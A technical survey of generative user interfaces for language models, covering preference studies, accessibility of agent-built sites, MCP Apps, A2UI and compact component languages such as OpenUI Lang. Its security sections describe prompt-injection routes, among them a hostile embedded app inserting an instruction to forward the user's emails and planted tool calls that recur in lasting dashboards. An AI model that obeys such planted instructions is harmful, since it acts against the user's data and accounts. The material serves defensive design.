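In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a structured plan before it writes the page. It first turns the user's question into a list of requirements, then plans the interface at two levels. The upper level is a directed graph whose nodes are views and whose edges are the ways to move between them. For someone who wants to understand quantum physics, the path might run from a home view to tutorials, then a simulation, then a glossary.

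At the lower level, each component is a finite state machine with a set of states *S*, a set of events *E*, an initial state *s₀* and a transition function *δ*: *S* × *E* → *S*, which gives the next state for every combination of state and event. A help window, for example, has the states "open" and "closed", and clicking the Help button changes it from closed to open. Such a plan looks much like a declarative specification, but the model translates it into HTML, CSS and JavaScript instead of having a renderer interpret it. The model uses ready-made parts such as maps and charts, and can make mistakes in the translation.

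To refine the page, the model then writes a marking scheme for the particular question, produces several versions and scores each out of 100. It revises the best one until a version scores at least 90 or it has completed five rounds. This can take several minutes.

Chen and colleagues tested the system with Claude 3.7 on 100 queries, and three people judged each pair of results. The majority preferred the generated interface to Claude 3.7's text reply for 84% of queries and the text for 12%. Against GPT-4o's text replies, the split was 69% to 30%. The system also won 75% to 17% against pages that Claude 3.7 wrote when simply asked to help with a user interface, so the extra steps helped.

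The structured plan contributed little to the system's performance. The researchers compared the full system with versions that had parts removed. A version with a plan in ordinary language and no refinement won 13% of comparisons. Using the structured plan instead raised this to 17%, a gain small enough to be chance in a test of this size. Adding refinement with a general marking scheme raised it to 31%, and the full system's remaining advantage came from marking schemes written for each question. For the quantum physics page, a simulation whose particles gathered in meaningless clusters passed the general scheme. The tailored scheme required a demonstration of wave-particle duality, and the resulting page included one. Every version had some kind of plan, so the test doesn't show how a page would turn out without one.

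The advantage over chat shrank when people brought their own questions. Across 380 queries from 76 participants, the generated interface won 50.8% of comparisons and chat won 41.1%. Chen and colleagues used a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for this test, so the change of questions may not explain the whole drop from 84%. But their original queries included many explicit requests for something interactive, which favours an interface. People ask chatbots many questions that need only a paragraph, and the system builds an interface for those too.

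### What code adds to a catalog

One of the Google system's sample pages explains fractals. As the user moves the mouse over the Mandelbrot set, a second drawing shows the Julia set for the point under the cursor, and sliders build a Koch snowflake one step at a time. An agent couldn't assemble this page from A2UI's basic catalog, which has no drawing surface and no functions for the calculation. A host's developers could add a fractal explorer, but only if they foresaw the need. Another user might ask for an ant colony, or for a game that teaches a five-year-old binary numbers through basketball. Executable code is most useful for requests like these, where the behaviour is new and too few people want it to justify building a component.

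A generated page would also solve the display part of the restaurant's problem, since it could show table 9 beside the kitchen door and highlight the table when the user taps it. It couldn't book the table, because Google's published instructions require the model to remove any control without a working service behind it, and Chen and colleagues' pages also have no server-side logic. The host would have to give the page a way to send the user's choice, then check whatever the page sent.

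Many of the test prompts didn't need this freedom. An agent could answer "Which gaming console is the best?" well with a good comparison table from a catalog. When Chen and colleagues sorted their raters' written comments by theme, visual appeal accounted for 23.4%, the organisation of information for 14.9%, and the quality of interaction for only 5.5%. Well-designed catalog components can provide the first two. Neither study tested a catalog, so some of the preference they measured may be for good layout rather than for anything that requires code.

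Interactive behaviour is also harder for models to get right than appearance. *I-WebGenBench* (2026) tested models on 201 tasks in building interactive scientific applications. The models reliably produced pages that compiled and looked complete, but struggled to make the interactive behaviour coherent. The benchmark left out some leading models, including Claude, so the best available models may do better.

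Claude uses generated code more modestly, to add charts, diagrams and other interactive visuals to its replies. Anthropic introduced the feature in March 2026 on all plans, switched on by default. A user who asks about compound interest gets a curve to experiment with, according to Anthropic's *Claude now creates interactive charts, diagrams and visualizations*. Claude adds a visual when it decides one would help or when the user requests one. Anthropic's *Can Claude produce images?* says that Claude makes these visuals with HTML and SVG, a text format for drawings.

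The visuals appear in the conversation and are temporary, but users can download them or save them as artifacts, Anthropic's name for lasting documents or tools. For recipes and the weather, Claude uses formats that Anthropic designed in advance. This split is sensible because a weather card, unlike the best diagram for an unusual question, looks much the same for everyone.

### Pages that differ from each other and from the host

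Google's system chooses a style for each page by default, but a page that carries a company's brand, or a tool that someone uses every day, needs a more consistent look than a temporary diagram. Leviathan and colleagues showed that developers can set the style by describing colours and fonts in the instructions. They tried two such descriptions, "Classic" and "Wizard Green", and found that the pages followed them, including in the generated images and icons. They gave screenshots as examples but didn't measure how often a page departed from the style.

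A written style guide probably isn't enough for a demanding designer. *GUIDE* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets designers correct sample screens and uses the corrections to adjust both the generator's prompt and a model that scores its output. Twelve practitioners used it, then rated screens without knowing which system had made them. They significantly preferred screens from their adjusted generator to screens from one that had only examples and a model-written style guide. The group was small, but the second generator was a reasonable version of what a company might otherwise use.

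A catalog doesn't guarantee a consistent design either. Lee and colleagues note that approved components can combine in ways that clash with the rest of an application, and that a strict catalog can exclude a custom control the designer would have accepted. Designers see only samples of what any generator makes, but with a catalog they can inspect every component in advance, though not every arrangement.

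Users also expect an interface to keep the structure they have given it. In *Maru* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 12 people worked through tasks such as planning a picnic, and the system generated a new interface for each request. Participants approved 71% of the interfaces in the first half of a session but only 33% in the second. One participant asked the system to add activities to the existing calendar, but it made a new calendar instead. Another version of the system recorded how each user grouped, ranked and named things as rules, and applied them to every new interface. Its approval rate fell less, from 74% to 61%, although old rules sometimes interfered when a user changed the subject.

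The decline comes from composing the interface afresh for each request, not from free-form code, since both versions filled fixed component types from JSON. A2UI's component IDs let an agent edit the existing calendar but don't require it to. A system that rewrites the whole page has more chances to lose something, because it must reproduce everything the user wanted to keep.

### Accessibility

Google's published instructions require a text description for every image, but don't cover colour contrast or keyboard use. The best measurements of what models do without accessibility guidance come from coding agents, which build whole websites. For *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had three agents and four models build 90 React sites across three projects: a course catalogue, a meal planner and a travel journal with charts. The prompts described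 features and left accessibility to the agent.

The researchers moved through each site as a user would and ran three automated checkers along the way. The checkers test a page against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the standard behind accessibility law in the United States and Europe. None of the 90 sites passed. An average of 80 elements per site had a violation, ranging from 2 to 425. Every site had text with too little contrast, 58 had controls whose name or role was missing or wrong for a screen reader, and 22 had parts that a keyboard user couldn't operate. Twenty-five of the 30 travel journal sites had faults in the charts or other graphics.

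Yet 80 of the 90 sites passed every test of whether their features worked, so checking that a site works doesn't show whether it is accessible. Three blind testers each tried two sites from each project, one built with extra accessibility guidance and one without. Each tester found between 2 and 10 problems per site on those built without it. When the researchers repeated the same setup three times, the best and worst accessibility scores differed by an average of 6.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

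These were multi-page sites, and the agents spent about half of their actions on testing. A page that a model writes in a minute for a chat reply is simpler but gets less checking, so it could do better or worse than these sites, and it may not pass.

Human-written code is a weak standard for judging the accessibility of generated code. Huq and colleagues report that, in earlier studies, models wrote slightly more accessible code than people did. But *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) cites the 2026 WebAIM Million, a yearly survey of popular home pages, which lists AI-assisted coding as a likely contributor to that year's decline in accessibility. The two findings are compatible if people now publish more complicated pages and check them less. A host with a carefully tested catalog, however, is comparing generated code with its own components rather than with the average website.

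*Automating the Application of HCI Principles* (Conklin, Capra and North, 2026) proposes putting accessibility rules into skill files, which an agent loads when it builds an interface, and rejecting any component that fails a check. The paper offers no measurements, but Huq and colleagues tested two existing skills of this kind on 24 of their setups. One gave general accessibility guidance, and the other came with scripts for checking contrast.

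| Average over 24 sites | No skill | General skill | Contrast skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility score (0–100) | 88.1 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| Elements with too little contrast | 12.5% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Feature tests passed | 97.4% | 78.4% | 94.3% |
| Tokens used | 2.84 million | 4.36 million | 4.01 million |

Both skills helped, but no site became fully accessible, and the general skill broke many features that had worked. Agents with the general skill ran an accessibility check in only 11 of 24 cases. A file of instructions is therefore not yet the hard constraint that Conklin and colleagues have in mind. To enforce such a constraint, the host's own software would have to run the checks and reject any page that failed, which would make the user wait longer.

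A catalog would make some faults easier to prevent. Huq and colleagues suspect that a single poor colour choice often spread through a whole site, and a host that controls the styling can correct it once for every interface. Other faults could occur with either approach. One generated button showed the words "EpochHistory, in context" but had the accessible name "Go to course catalog", so someone using speech control might say the visible words and get no response. An A2UI agent can create the same mismatch by setting an explicit label.

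Writing a page for one person also allows the model to adapt it to that person's accessibility needs, which a fixed design can't do. *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (2026) draws on six studies with blind, low-vision and older users of online marketplaces, where sellers' listings are often inaccessible. One intervention rewrote a listing's HTML for screen readers at the moment of use. A blind buyer who can't use the original listing benefits from the new version even if it still has faults.

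## MCP Apps: interface code supplied by a tool server, and its combination with A2UI

The restaurant's developers could write the seat map's code once and supply it, along with their booking tools, to any assistant their customers use, so that a model doesn't have to write it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside services. A service runs an MCP server, which offers tools that the application's model can call, such as one that finds free tables.

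MCP tools originally returned only text and data. MCP Apps, an official extension since January 2026, lets a tool come with an HTML interface. Its designers drew on two earlier systems, the community project MCP-UI and OpenAI's Apps SDK, which had solved the same problem in incompatible ways. Claude, ChatGPT, VS Code and Cursor supported the extension by April, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Apps* (2026).

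### From a tool call to a seat map

Salomon, Yosef and colleagues (2025), in *SEP-1865*, specify how a tool declares its interface. The tool's description contains the address of an HTML page on the same server:

```json
{
  "name": "show_tables",
  "description": "Show free tables on a floor plan",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"time": {"type": "string"}}
  },
  "_meta": {
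    "ui": {"resourceUri": "ui://restaurant/seat-map"}
  }
}
```

The host fetches the page from the server with a `resources/read` request. It can do this as soon as it connects, before the model calls any tools. If a host doesn't support MCP Apps, the tool still works and returns text.

A host that is a web page must use two nested frames. The outer frame holds a small proxy page that the host serves from a different origin, and the inner frame holds the seat map. The proxy relays messages and applies the network rules described below. It can safely have both `allow-scripts` and `allow-same-origin` because its origin differs from the host's. A framed page on the host's own origin could use that combination to remove its sandbox.

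Once loaded, the seat map sends `ui/initialize`, and the host replies with details such as the user's language, the available space and whether dark mode is on. The host then sends the tool call's arguments, followed by its result. The result can have separate parts for the model and the interface. For example, the model might receive "Three tables are free at 8:15" while the map receives the position of every table in the room. The host keeps those positions out of the model's context.

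Suppose the user taps table 9. The seat map sends the host this message through `postMessage`, the browser's function for communication between frames:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "hold_table",
    "arguments": {"table": 9, "time": "20:15"}
  }
}
```

The host forwards the call to the restaurant's server and returns the result to the map, bypassing the model. In a keynote summarised by the Agentic AI Foundation, Salomon and Yosef described a longer route, in which a click goes to the host and then back through the model. The specification allows both routes. A developer can also reserve a tool for the interface, and the host must then leave it off the model's list of tools.

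The shorter route saves tokens. In the Agentic AI Foundation's example, a user flips through 100 pages of a document without typing, which uses no tokens. The app can record the current page for the model to read when the user next asks something.

### Code written in advance and code written on request

MCP-UI returned its HTML inside the result of a tool call, so the host received the code just before displaying it. Salomon and colleagues decided against this, partly because it made review difficult. The Model Context Protocol project's original proposal (2025) already had servers declare their pages beforehand, so hosts could fetch and review them before any tool ran.

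A host can therefore review the seat map when the user connects the restaurant's server, and check later copies by their hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The restaurant's developers can also test the map with a screen reader before releasing it, and go back to the previous version if the new one fails.

A page that a model writes for a single question has no previous version. Software can scan it just before it appears, but nobody can read and test it first.

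A server can change what it sends from a declared address. The specification recommends review but does not require it, and the Agentic AI Foundation notes that a server can generate its HTML dynamically. A host would notice a change only if it checked each copy's hash, and the hash covers only the file itself. If the map loads a drawing library from another website, the owner of that site can change the library without changing the hash. A host that relies on review should require each app to be a single file containing all its scripts, which is how developers usually package these apps.

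An unchanged file can still run new code if it accepts scripts as input. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Claude's generated visuals run on MCP Apps, so the same kind of frame may hold a map that a developer tested or a diagram that a model wrote seconds ago, and a host can't distinguish the two by their format.

Reviewed code can still have a cross-site scripting flaw, for instance if the seat map inserts guests' comments as HTML. MCP Apps' default content security policy would limit what a script planted in a comment could reach, but it wouldn't stop the script from running, because it permits scripts written directly in the HTML, which a single-file page needs.

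### What the frame can still do

The Model Context Protocol (2026) launch announcement describes the extension as "running code you didn't write". The sandbox keeps that code from reading the host's page, cookies or stored data, and from redirecting the host's window to another address. Unless the server declares otherwise, the code can't contact any outside site.

The server declares exceptions in the metadata it sends with the page. It can list origins for data connections, images and scripts, and nested frames. The host must block every origin that isn't listed and may also block some that are listed. But the server's operator writes the list, and a dishonest operator could include a site that collects stolen data.

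The operator doesn't need an exception to the network rules to collect what the user types into the map, because it can go back to the restaurant's server as an argument of a tool call. The rules help stop a planted script from sending data to a third party, but they don't protect users from the company that supplied the interface. Users should be as careful with what they type in the frame as they would be on that company's website.

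By default, an interface can also call any tool on its own server, including one that cancels a booking. The call includes no proof that the user pressed anything, so a script could send it unprompted. Hosts can ask the user for approval first, but the specification doesn't require it. Asking at every tap would make the seat map unusable, so a host has to distinguish harmless calls from those with serious consequences. OpenAI advises developers to require human confirmation for irreversible operations.

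The interface can also communicate with the model. A `ui/message` request adds text to the conversation in the user's role, and `ui/update-model-context` supplies material for the model's next turn. A hostile seat map could use either to insert an instruction, such as forwarding the user's latest emails. The browser's sandbox doesn't prevent this, because the host deliberately opened the channel that carries the text. The host may show such text to the user or ask for consent, which would be wise whenever the model has access to other services.

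Salomon and colleagues list misleading content as a remaining risk and advise hosts to mark the frame's boundary clearly. Yet their specification lets a server request a frame without a border, though the host can ignore the request and draw one. It also lets the host pass its own colours and fonts to the page. These options help a legitimate seat map fit into the conversation, but they would also help a fake payment form fit in.

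### Three ways to combine the formats

Google has published three patterns for using A2UI and MCP Apps together.

In *A2UI over MCP*, the server supplies an A2UI description instead of HTML, and the host draws it with its own components. A2UI's current guide uses a recipe card as its example. The tool's description points to a layout at `a2ui://recipe-card`, which the host fetches once and keeps. Each tool call then returns only new values for the data model, such as the title and cooking time. When the user presses a button, the host reports the press to the server by calling a tool named `a2ui_action`. The host can review the layout in advance, as it would an HTML page, and the layout has the advantage of containing no code. But the host needs an A2UI renderer, and the server can use only the components in the host's catalog.

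*A2UI in MCP Apps* works in hosts that have no A2UI renderer, because the HTML app includes its own. In Google's example, a text editor, the user highlights a passage, a model behind the server chooses controls for revising it, and the app displays them beside the text. The developer's code stays the same between requests, and the model supplies only data. This is a good way to vary the controls with each request while using code that the host can review. However, the catalog belongs to the app's developer, so it protects the app from the model's mistakes, and the host still depends on the sandbox for protection from the app.

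*MCP Apps in A2UI* places an HTML app among the host's native components. Google's demonstration puts a game of Pong between two native score cards.

### A tap on table 9, inside an A2UI form

The booking form could use the same arrangement, with the date, time and party size as native fields and the seat map in a frame below them. The host's developers first add a component called `McpApp` to their catalog. The agent can then request it like any other. With the properties from A2UI's integration guide, whose example uses version 0.9, the entry might look like this:

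```json
{
  "id": "map",
  "component": "McpApp",
  "title": "Choose a table",
  "content": "<!DOCTYPE html><html>...</html>",
  "allowedTools": ["choose_table"]
}
```

The agent obtains the HTML from the restaurant's MCP server and copies it into `content`. Above the map, a native label displays the value at `/booking/table`. A tap on table 9 then takes this path:

1. The script in the inner frame highlights the table and posts a request for `choose_table`.
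2. The proxy frame relays the request to the `McpApp` component, which passes it to the A2UI renderer.
3. The renderer sends the request to the agent as an action.
4. The agent checks with the restaurant's server that the table is free, then sends an `updateDataModel` message that sets `/booking/table` to 9.
5. The renderer changes the label to "Table 9".

The script has no access to the label and can change it only through the agent. The map and the form keep separate records, so the two can differ. If someone else has just taken table 9, the agent won't write the number, but the map will keep highlighting the table until the agent or server signals it to stop.

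A newer sample in the same guide, a project board built for version 1.0, updates the interface faster because it doesn't wait for the agent. When the user drags a card to another column, the app sends the changed board to the `McpApp` component, which writes it into the surface's data model. Native counters next to the board then update at once.

The direct updates that allow this speed also give the app's code some control over native text. If the seat map could write to the path that supplies the booking form's price, a malicious map could display a false price as the host's native text. A host that allows direct updates should let each app write only to the paths it needs.

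### How much of A2UI's safety remains

With an ordinary catalog, the agent sends component types and properties, "never raw HTML, CSS, or executable scripts", according to A2UI's documentation. Once the catalog contains `McpApp`, that component's `content` property can hold all three. The validator checks only that `content` is text, so any web page would pass. The host can still validate the date picker and the button, but its catalog no longer limits what can happen on the surface.

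In the part of the screen that the wrapper occupies, the iframe replaces the catalog as the security boundary. Google's claim that the wrapper leaves the host's security boundaries undisturbed is therefore too generous. The A2UI project's own overview is more accurate in describing such wrappers as putting security "firmly in the developer's hands".

The combination also loses some of the benefit MCP Apps gets from declaring pages in advance. In MCP Apps, the host fetches the page directly from the server. In Google's pattern, the agent fetches the page and passes it to the host, so a dishonest remote agent could alter the code. A model that had read a planted instruction could also write its own page and put it in `content`, and nothing would indicate to the host that the restaurant's developers hadn't written it.

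A host can close this gap by accepting only pages whose hash it has approved. It could also refuse all HTML from agents and let them name an app that the host has already fetched. The guide's example schema allows such a reference, since `content` can be an object with an ID instead of text.

The setup in A2UI's integration guide serves the proxy page from the host's own origin, which the MCP Apps specification forbids. The app is still isolated because the setup leaves `allow-same-origin` off the inner frame. But if a developer later added that keyword so that a map app could save a user's preferences, the app would share the host's origin and could read the host's page. If the proxy had a separate origin, the same mistake would expose only the proxy.

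The guide is also inconsistent about popups. It includes `allow-popups` in the permissions for the inner frame, then describes leaving it out as a defence against data leaking through new windows. Anyone who copies the permissions as written doesn't get that defence. The guide sets no content security policy for the embedded app, although MCP Apps requires one and sandbox permissions don't restrict network requests.

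Developers can correct all of these faults. The combination can then be about as safe as MCP Apps, which is a reasonable standard for a seat map but lower than that of A2UI on its own. A host that works with many remote agents can keep A2UI's standard for those it doesn't trust by putting `McpApp` in a separate catalog, offering that catalog only to trusted agents, and rejecting the component from all others.

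### Isolation or native components

Isolation lets a host display a company's interface "without trusting the server author completely", in the words of the Model Context Protocol documentation. The company can also release a new version without waiting for the host's developers. The same code should work in every assistant that supports the extension, so a restaurant doesn't have to persuade each assistant's developers to add a `SeatMap` to their catalog.

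An isolated app will never match its host's interface exactly. Salomon and colleagues standardised colours, typography, borders and shadows. They left out spacing, because layouts break when it changes, and shared components, because no single library works in every host. Each supplier therefore builds its own buttons and date pickers, and a screen reader may work with some suppliers' controls but not others.

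Native components avoid these problems, and the host doesn't have to confine any supplied code. Native components also make it clearer who is asking for information. When every text field in the conversation belongs to the host, its developers can add a rule that no agent may ask for a password. They can't reliably enforce that rule inside a frame whose contents they don't control.

The booking page benefits from both a frame and native components. The map belongs in a frame because showing where the tables are is worth the extra code, and a mistake there is easy to correct. The date, the party size and the final button should be native. Next to the button, the host should show the table and price confirmed by the restaurant's server, not values from the map. This protects the user from a faulty or compromised map, but not from a dishonest restaurant.

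## ChatGPT's Intelligent UI and compact component languages

A2UI and MCP Apps are designed for agents and hosts that may belong to different organisations. OpenAI doesn't need a shared standard when its own model writes answers for its own app. On 7 October 2026 it began releasing Intelligent UI, a ChatGPT feature in which GPT-6 composes answers from a library of native components. A compiler translates the model's output into visible controls as the model generates it.

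OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list calculators, bill splitters, games and side-by-side comparisons as examples of Intelligent UI. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI全面上线GPT-6并推出智能界面，聊天框变身应用生成器* (2026), a Chinese news report, a user who asks how a seven-speed bicycle works gets a diagram, and clicking a part highlights it and shows an explanation. The model decides what to put on the screen and how the parts respond, whereas the flashcards ChatGPT gained two weeks earlier always work the same way.

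OpenAI trained GPT-6 to choose an answer's content, layout and interaction, including whether to use a visual layout or reply in plain text when that works best. By contrast, Google's published instructions for its page generator require an interactive application even when a sentence would be enough.

Paying users got the feature with GPT-6 Sol, and free users got it a day later with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. ChatGPT's Pro reasoning option, which runs on the flagship GPT-6 Astra, didn't support it. OpenAI gives no reason, but a feature that depends on training may have to be added to each model separately.

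Early results were uneven. In *I made 4 apps with ChatGPT's Intelligent UI*, Pathak (2026), a technology journalist who otherwise prefers Claude, tried four everyday uses and concluded that the feature was "not ready for prime time". Pathak finds Claude's interactive artifacts useful but describes them as "big, clunky HTML pages", a problem that native components ought to solve.

OpenAI has not published the syntax GPT-6 writes, the full list of components and their properties, or the compiler's rules for accepting and rejecting output, so it is unclear how much logic the model supplies. For example, a bill splitter has to divide one number the user types by another. The component library could contain a finished bill splitter, or the model could write the formula itself, and the result would look the same on the screen.

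### Control of the model, the library and the app

An A2UI host has to determine whether it can trust a remote agent and which catalog and protocol version the agent supports. OpenAI supplies the model, components and app for Intelligent UI, so it can settle these questions internally. It can also change the format without breaking anyone else's software, although it would still need to send answers that phones without the latest app update can display.

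This control also makes it practical to train the model on the format. A developer who uses someone else's model usually has to describe each component in the prompt and hope that the model follows the description. OpenAI can train GPT-6 on finished interfaces and correct its choices, including the choice to use no interface. A model developer could also train a model on an open format, but the format's designers can't make that happen.

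Model mistakes and prompt injection remain risks, as they do for any model that a host runs itself. ChatGPT reads web pages, and since late October users have been able to connect their iCloud mail and calendar, so an attacker can plant text in many places. 虎嗅网 warns that once a generated interface is connected to outside systems, a model's error can trigger a real operation, and it advises companies to guard against injection, unauthorised access and data leaks. Fixed components limit what a planted instruction can put on the screen, but not what a connected service will do when the user presses a button.

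ChatGPT uses native components for interfaces generated by OpenAI's own model and isolates interfaces that run other companies' code. If a restaurant wants its own seat map in ChatGPT, its server returns the map through MCP Apps, and OpenAI displays it in an iframe. This division is sensible, but outside developers can't add to the native library, and users have to trust OpenAI's checks without being able to read the rules.

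### One card in two notations

Developers who can't train a model have tried to make the format easier for a model to write. OpenUI Lang is a compact component language from Thesys, a company that makes tools for generative UI. Its toolkit turns a developer's component library into a system prompt that lists the components and the syntax rules. A parser reads the model's reply, checks it against the library's schema and passes the result to a renderer, which draws it with the developer's React components.

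Suppose the restaurant's agent wants to show which tables are free. In OpenUI Lang, the card could look like this:

```
root = Stack([heading, tables])
heading = TextContent("Free at 8:15 PM", "large-heavy")
tables = Table(columns, rows)
columns = [Col("Table", "number"), Col("Seats", "number"), Col("Place", "string")]
rows = [[4, 4, "Window"], [9, 4, "Kitchen door"], [12, 6, "Terrace"]]
```

Each line gives a name to a component or a piece of data, and other lines can use that name before its definition arrives.

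The framework json-render, from the software company Vercel, also restricts the model to a developer's components but has it write JSON. With the same components, the card would be:

```json
{
  "root": "stack",
  "elements": {
    "stack": {
      "type": "Stack",
      "props": {},
      "children": ["heading", "tables"]
    },
    "heading": {
      "type": "TextContent",
      "props": {"text": "Free at 8:15 PM", "size": "large-heavy"},
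      "children": []
    },
    "tables": {
      "type": "Table",
      "props": {
        "columns": [
          {"label": "Table", "type": "number"},
          {"label": "Seats", "type": "number"},
          {"label": "Place", "type": "string"}
        ],
        "rows": [
          [4, 4, "Window"],
          [9, 4, "Kitchen door"],
          [12, 6, "Terrace"]
        ]
      },
      "children": []
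    }
  }
}
```

Without optional spaces and line breaks, the JSON has 426 characters and the compact version has 244. Lossless Group, in notes on open standards, attributes OpenUI Lang's brevity to using less punctuation than JSON. In this card, punctuation accounts for a little over half of the saving. The rest comes from omitting names such as `props`, `children` and `label`, which OpenUI Lang doesn't need because the parser identifies each value by its position.

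Identifying properties by their position can cause errors. If the model reverses two values and writes `Col("number", "Table")`, a schema can catch the mistake only if it restricts the second value to a fixed set of types. If a component takes two free-text values, such as a title and a subtitle, the model can swap them and the result will still be valid. Developers also have to be careful when adding a property, because inserting it in the middle of the list would change the meaning of every saved interface that uses the component.

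A2UI Express is a compact language for A2UI, whose standard form is JSON. The model writes A2UI Express, and software compiles it to A2UI components. If the agent's side compiles it, the host receives ordinary A2UI messages, so it can validate them as before and doesn't need a second parser.

### What the token figures compare

The character counts are only a rough guide to the number of tokens. OpenUI, the project behind the language, publishes token counts for seven sample interfaces, measured with OpenAI's tokenizer library tiktoken and the GPT-5 encoder. The simplest sample closely resembles the restaurant's card. It has a heading above a table of employees, with four columns instead of three.

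| Format | Tokens for the employee table | Saving with OpenUI Lang |
|---|---|---|
| json-render | 340 | 56% |
| C1 JSON | 357 | 59% |
| OpenUI Lang | 148 | |

C1 JSON is Thesys's own earlier format. The project's headline claim of "up to 67% fewer tokens" is its best result against these JSON formats, and the reduction for the employee table is smaller. The comparison doesn't include A2UI or HTML, so it can't show how many tokens an application would save by switching from either.

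The layout of the samples may also inflate the saving. According to Lossless Group, the C1 sample fills 59 lines and the OpenUI Lang sample five. If the token count included the JSON's line breaks and indentation, a model that wrote its JSON without them would use fewer than 357 tokens.

All of these claimed figures measure only the length of the finished output and leave out the prompt that teaches the model the language. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, explains how to generate this prompt for OpenUI. One function produces a complete reference with every component, the syntax rules and examples, and the application sends it as the first message of each new conversation. JSON formats need instructions too, but models have seen a lot of JSON in training and very little OpenUI Lang. The figures also exclude reasoning and retries, so they don't show whether the shorter format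 is cheaper.

### Displaying a line before it is finished

OpenUI Lang requires the layout first, then the components, then the data. Suppose the model has got this far with the restaurant's card:

```
root = Stack([heading, tables])
heading = TextContent("Free at 8:15 PM", "large-heavy")
tables = Table(columns, rows)
columns = [Col("Table", "number"), Col("Seats", "number"), Col("Place", "string")]
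rows = [[4, 4, "Window"], [9, 4, "Kit
```

The first line specifies that the card has two parts, but neither has arrived yet. The second line supplies the heading, which the renderer can display immediately. The third line creates the table, and the fourth gives it column titles.

The last line is incomplete, and a parser can either wait for the rest or temporarily repair the line by adding the missing quotation mark and brackets to its own copy. After the repair, the table has two rows, and the second reads "Kit" until the model writes the remaining letters. The parser discards the earlier repair and makes a new one as each new piece arrives.

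Readers will hardly notice an unfinished word, but an unfinished number is more misleading because a price of 120 would first appear as 1 or 12. Running an unfinished tool call could do damage. If the agent is reserving a table for 12 people, the renderer might reserve one for a single guest. The OpenUI renderer for ByteDance's Lynx therefore delays all tool calls while the text is still arriving and suppresses errors that the rest of the text may resolve. The protection depends on the application correctly reporting when the stream has ended.

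An interface described in JSON can also be displayed gradually. Version 0.8 of A2UI (2025) streamed its messages as one JSON object per line, and a parser can repair unfinished JSON by the same method. A compact language makes gradual display easier because each line is short and defines one thing.

Some renderers also skip invalid lines. The documentation for *Streaming UI Script language*, which resembles OpenUI Lang, describes a parser that drops invalid lines and displays valid ones immediately, so one misplaced bracket doesn't blank the screen. But if the dropped line contained the restaurant's cancellation fee, the user would see a booking form that looked complete. An A2UI renderer rejects the whole faulty message and reports it to the agent, which is slower but safer when errors in a form have consequences. OpenUI's renderer can also return structured errors once the stream ends,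 so that the model can correct them.

### From data to program

For the table card, OpenUI Lang and JSON differ only in notation, although LangChain says of OpenUI Lang that "The model writes a program rather than a JSON spec." The five lines of OpenUI Lang contain no instructions that the JSON lacks, and the renderer treats both as a description.

JSON can contain logic. The chip maker Espressif has a JSON format for the screens of small devices that allows conditions in a file. In the example in Espressif's *Root*, a screen loads extra files if the device's language is Chinese. A JSON parser treats this condition as text, but Espressif's software evaluates it. Developers of a host that accepts JSON from an agent therefore need to know what its renderer does with the text inside.

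Most useful interfaces need a little logic. A2UI handles it with named functions, which have been part of the catalog since version 0.9. OpenUI Lang added much more in version 0.5, including variables, calls that read or change data, and sequences of actions. The restaurant's agent could now write:

```
root = Stack([summary])
summary = TextContent("Tables free: " + @Count(free.rows))
free = Query("list_tables", {size: $size}, {rows: []})
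$size = 4
```

`$size` is a variable that an input field could change. `Query` calls a tool named `list_tables` and uses an empty list until the result arrives. `@Count` counts the rows, and the plus sign joins the number to the text. If the user changes the party size, the renderer calls the tool again and updates the sentence without involving the model.

This resembles a spreadsheet, where cells hold formulas and a change in one cell updates those that depend on it. It also blurs the distinction between choosing among the host's behaviours and supplying new instructions. The host implements `Query` and `@Count`, but the agent connected them, and no developer had to foresee the combination.

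Repeating a card for each restaurant in a list always ends because the list is finite. But if a language also allows functions that call themselves, or loops that run until some condition holds, no general method can determine in advance, for every program, whether it will stop. Circular references can cause endless rendering even in a simple component language. If `a` contains `b` and `b` contains `a`, a renderer without safeguards will keep drawing until it crashes, so the parser has to check for such cycles. Finite repetition can still take too long. A list of 1,000 entries inside each entry of another list of 1,000 produces a million components, so a host needs to limit the total.

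For security, the tools an interface can call matter more than whether its language counts as a programming language. A long calculation that can only change the words on the screen is less dangerous than a single line that cancels a booking when the form opens. The host can allow `list_tables` and either refuse `cancel_booking` or allow it only after a click. It can check this before displaying anything if every tool name appears in the text as a fixed string. If the language let an agent assemble tool names while the interface runs, the host would have to check each call as it happened.

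The risks are greater when an interface outlasts the conversation. Thesys' *openui-app*, a set of instructions for agents, describes lasting applications written in the same language, such as dashboards and trackers. They can store data in a database and refresh on a schedule, and at each refresh the software calls the tools directly, without a model. This is cheaper and more predictable than asking a model to rebuild the dashboard every morning. But if a planted instruction adds an unwanted tool call to the application, that call will run at every refresh. A host should show the user which tools such an application may call, and ask again if an edit adds one.

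A language can also allow ordinary code directly. *Streaming UI Script language* allows multiline text and recommends it for the bodies of `Script(...)` components. If the renderer runs that body as a script, the host has to confine it, as it would the HTML in an `McpApp` component.

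## Controlled tests of cost, speed and reliability

OpenUI's published token counts leave out reasoning and retries. Huang measured both in October 2026 by having four models answer the same 20 requests in HTML with JavaScript and in ExplainSpec, a declarative format for animations. The ExplainSpec specifications were 25 to 48% shorter than the HTML pages. Yet with reasoning on, no model produced them significantly faster, and they were less reliable.

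The experiment compares the two approaches directly, which the preference studies by Leviathan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues didn't do. But it didn't test A2UI. An animated algorithm needs far more computation than a booking form, and the models learned ExplainSpec only from the prompt.

### The format the models had to learn

An ExplainSpec document is a JSON object that gives adjustable parameters, starting values, a timeline of steps and the shapes to draw. In simplified form, an animation that doubles a number until it reaches a limit could look like this:

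```json
{
  "params": {"limit": {"min": 10, "max": 500, "default": 100}},
  "state": {"n": 1},
  "steps": [
    {"while": "n < limit", "steps": [
      {"compute": {"n": "n * 2"}, "dur": "0.5"}
    ]}
  ],
  "expose": ["n"],
  "objects": [{"type": "text", "text": "=n"}]
}
```

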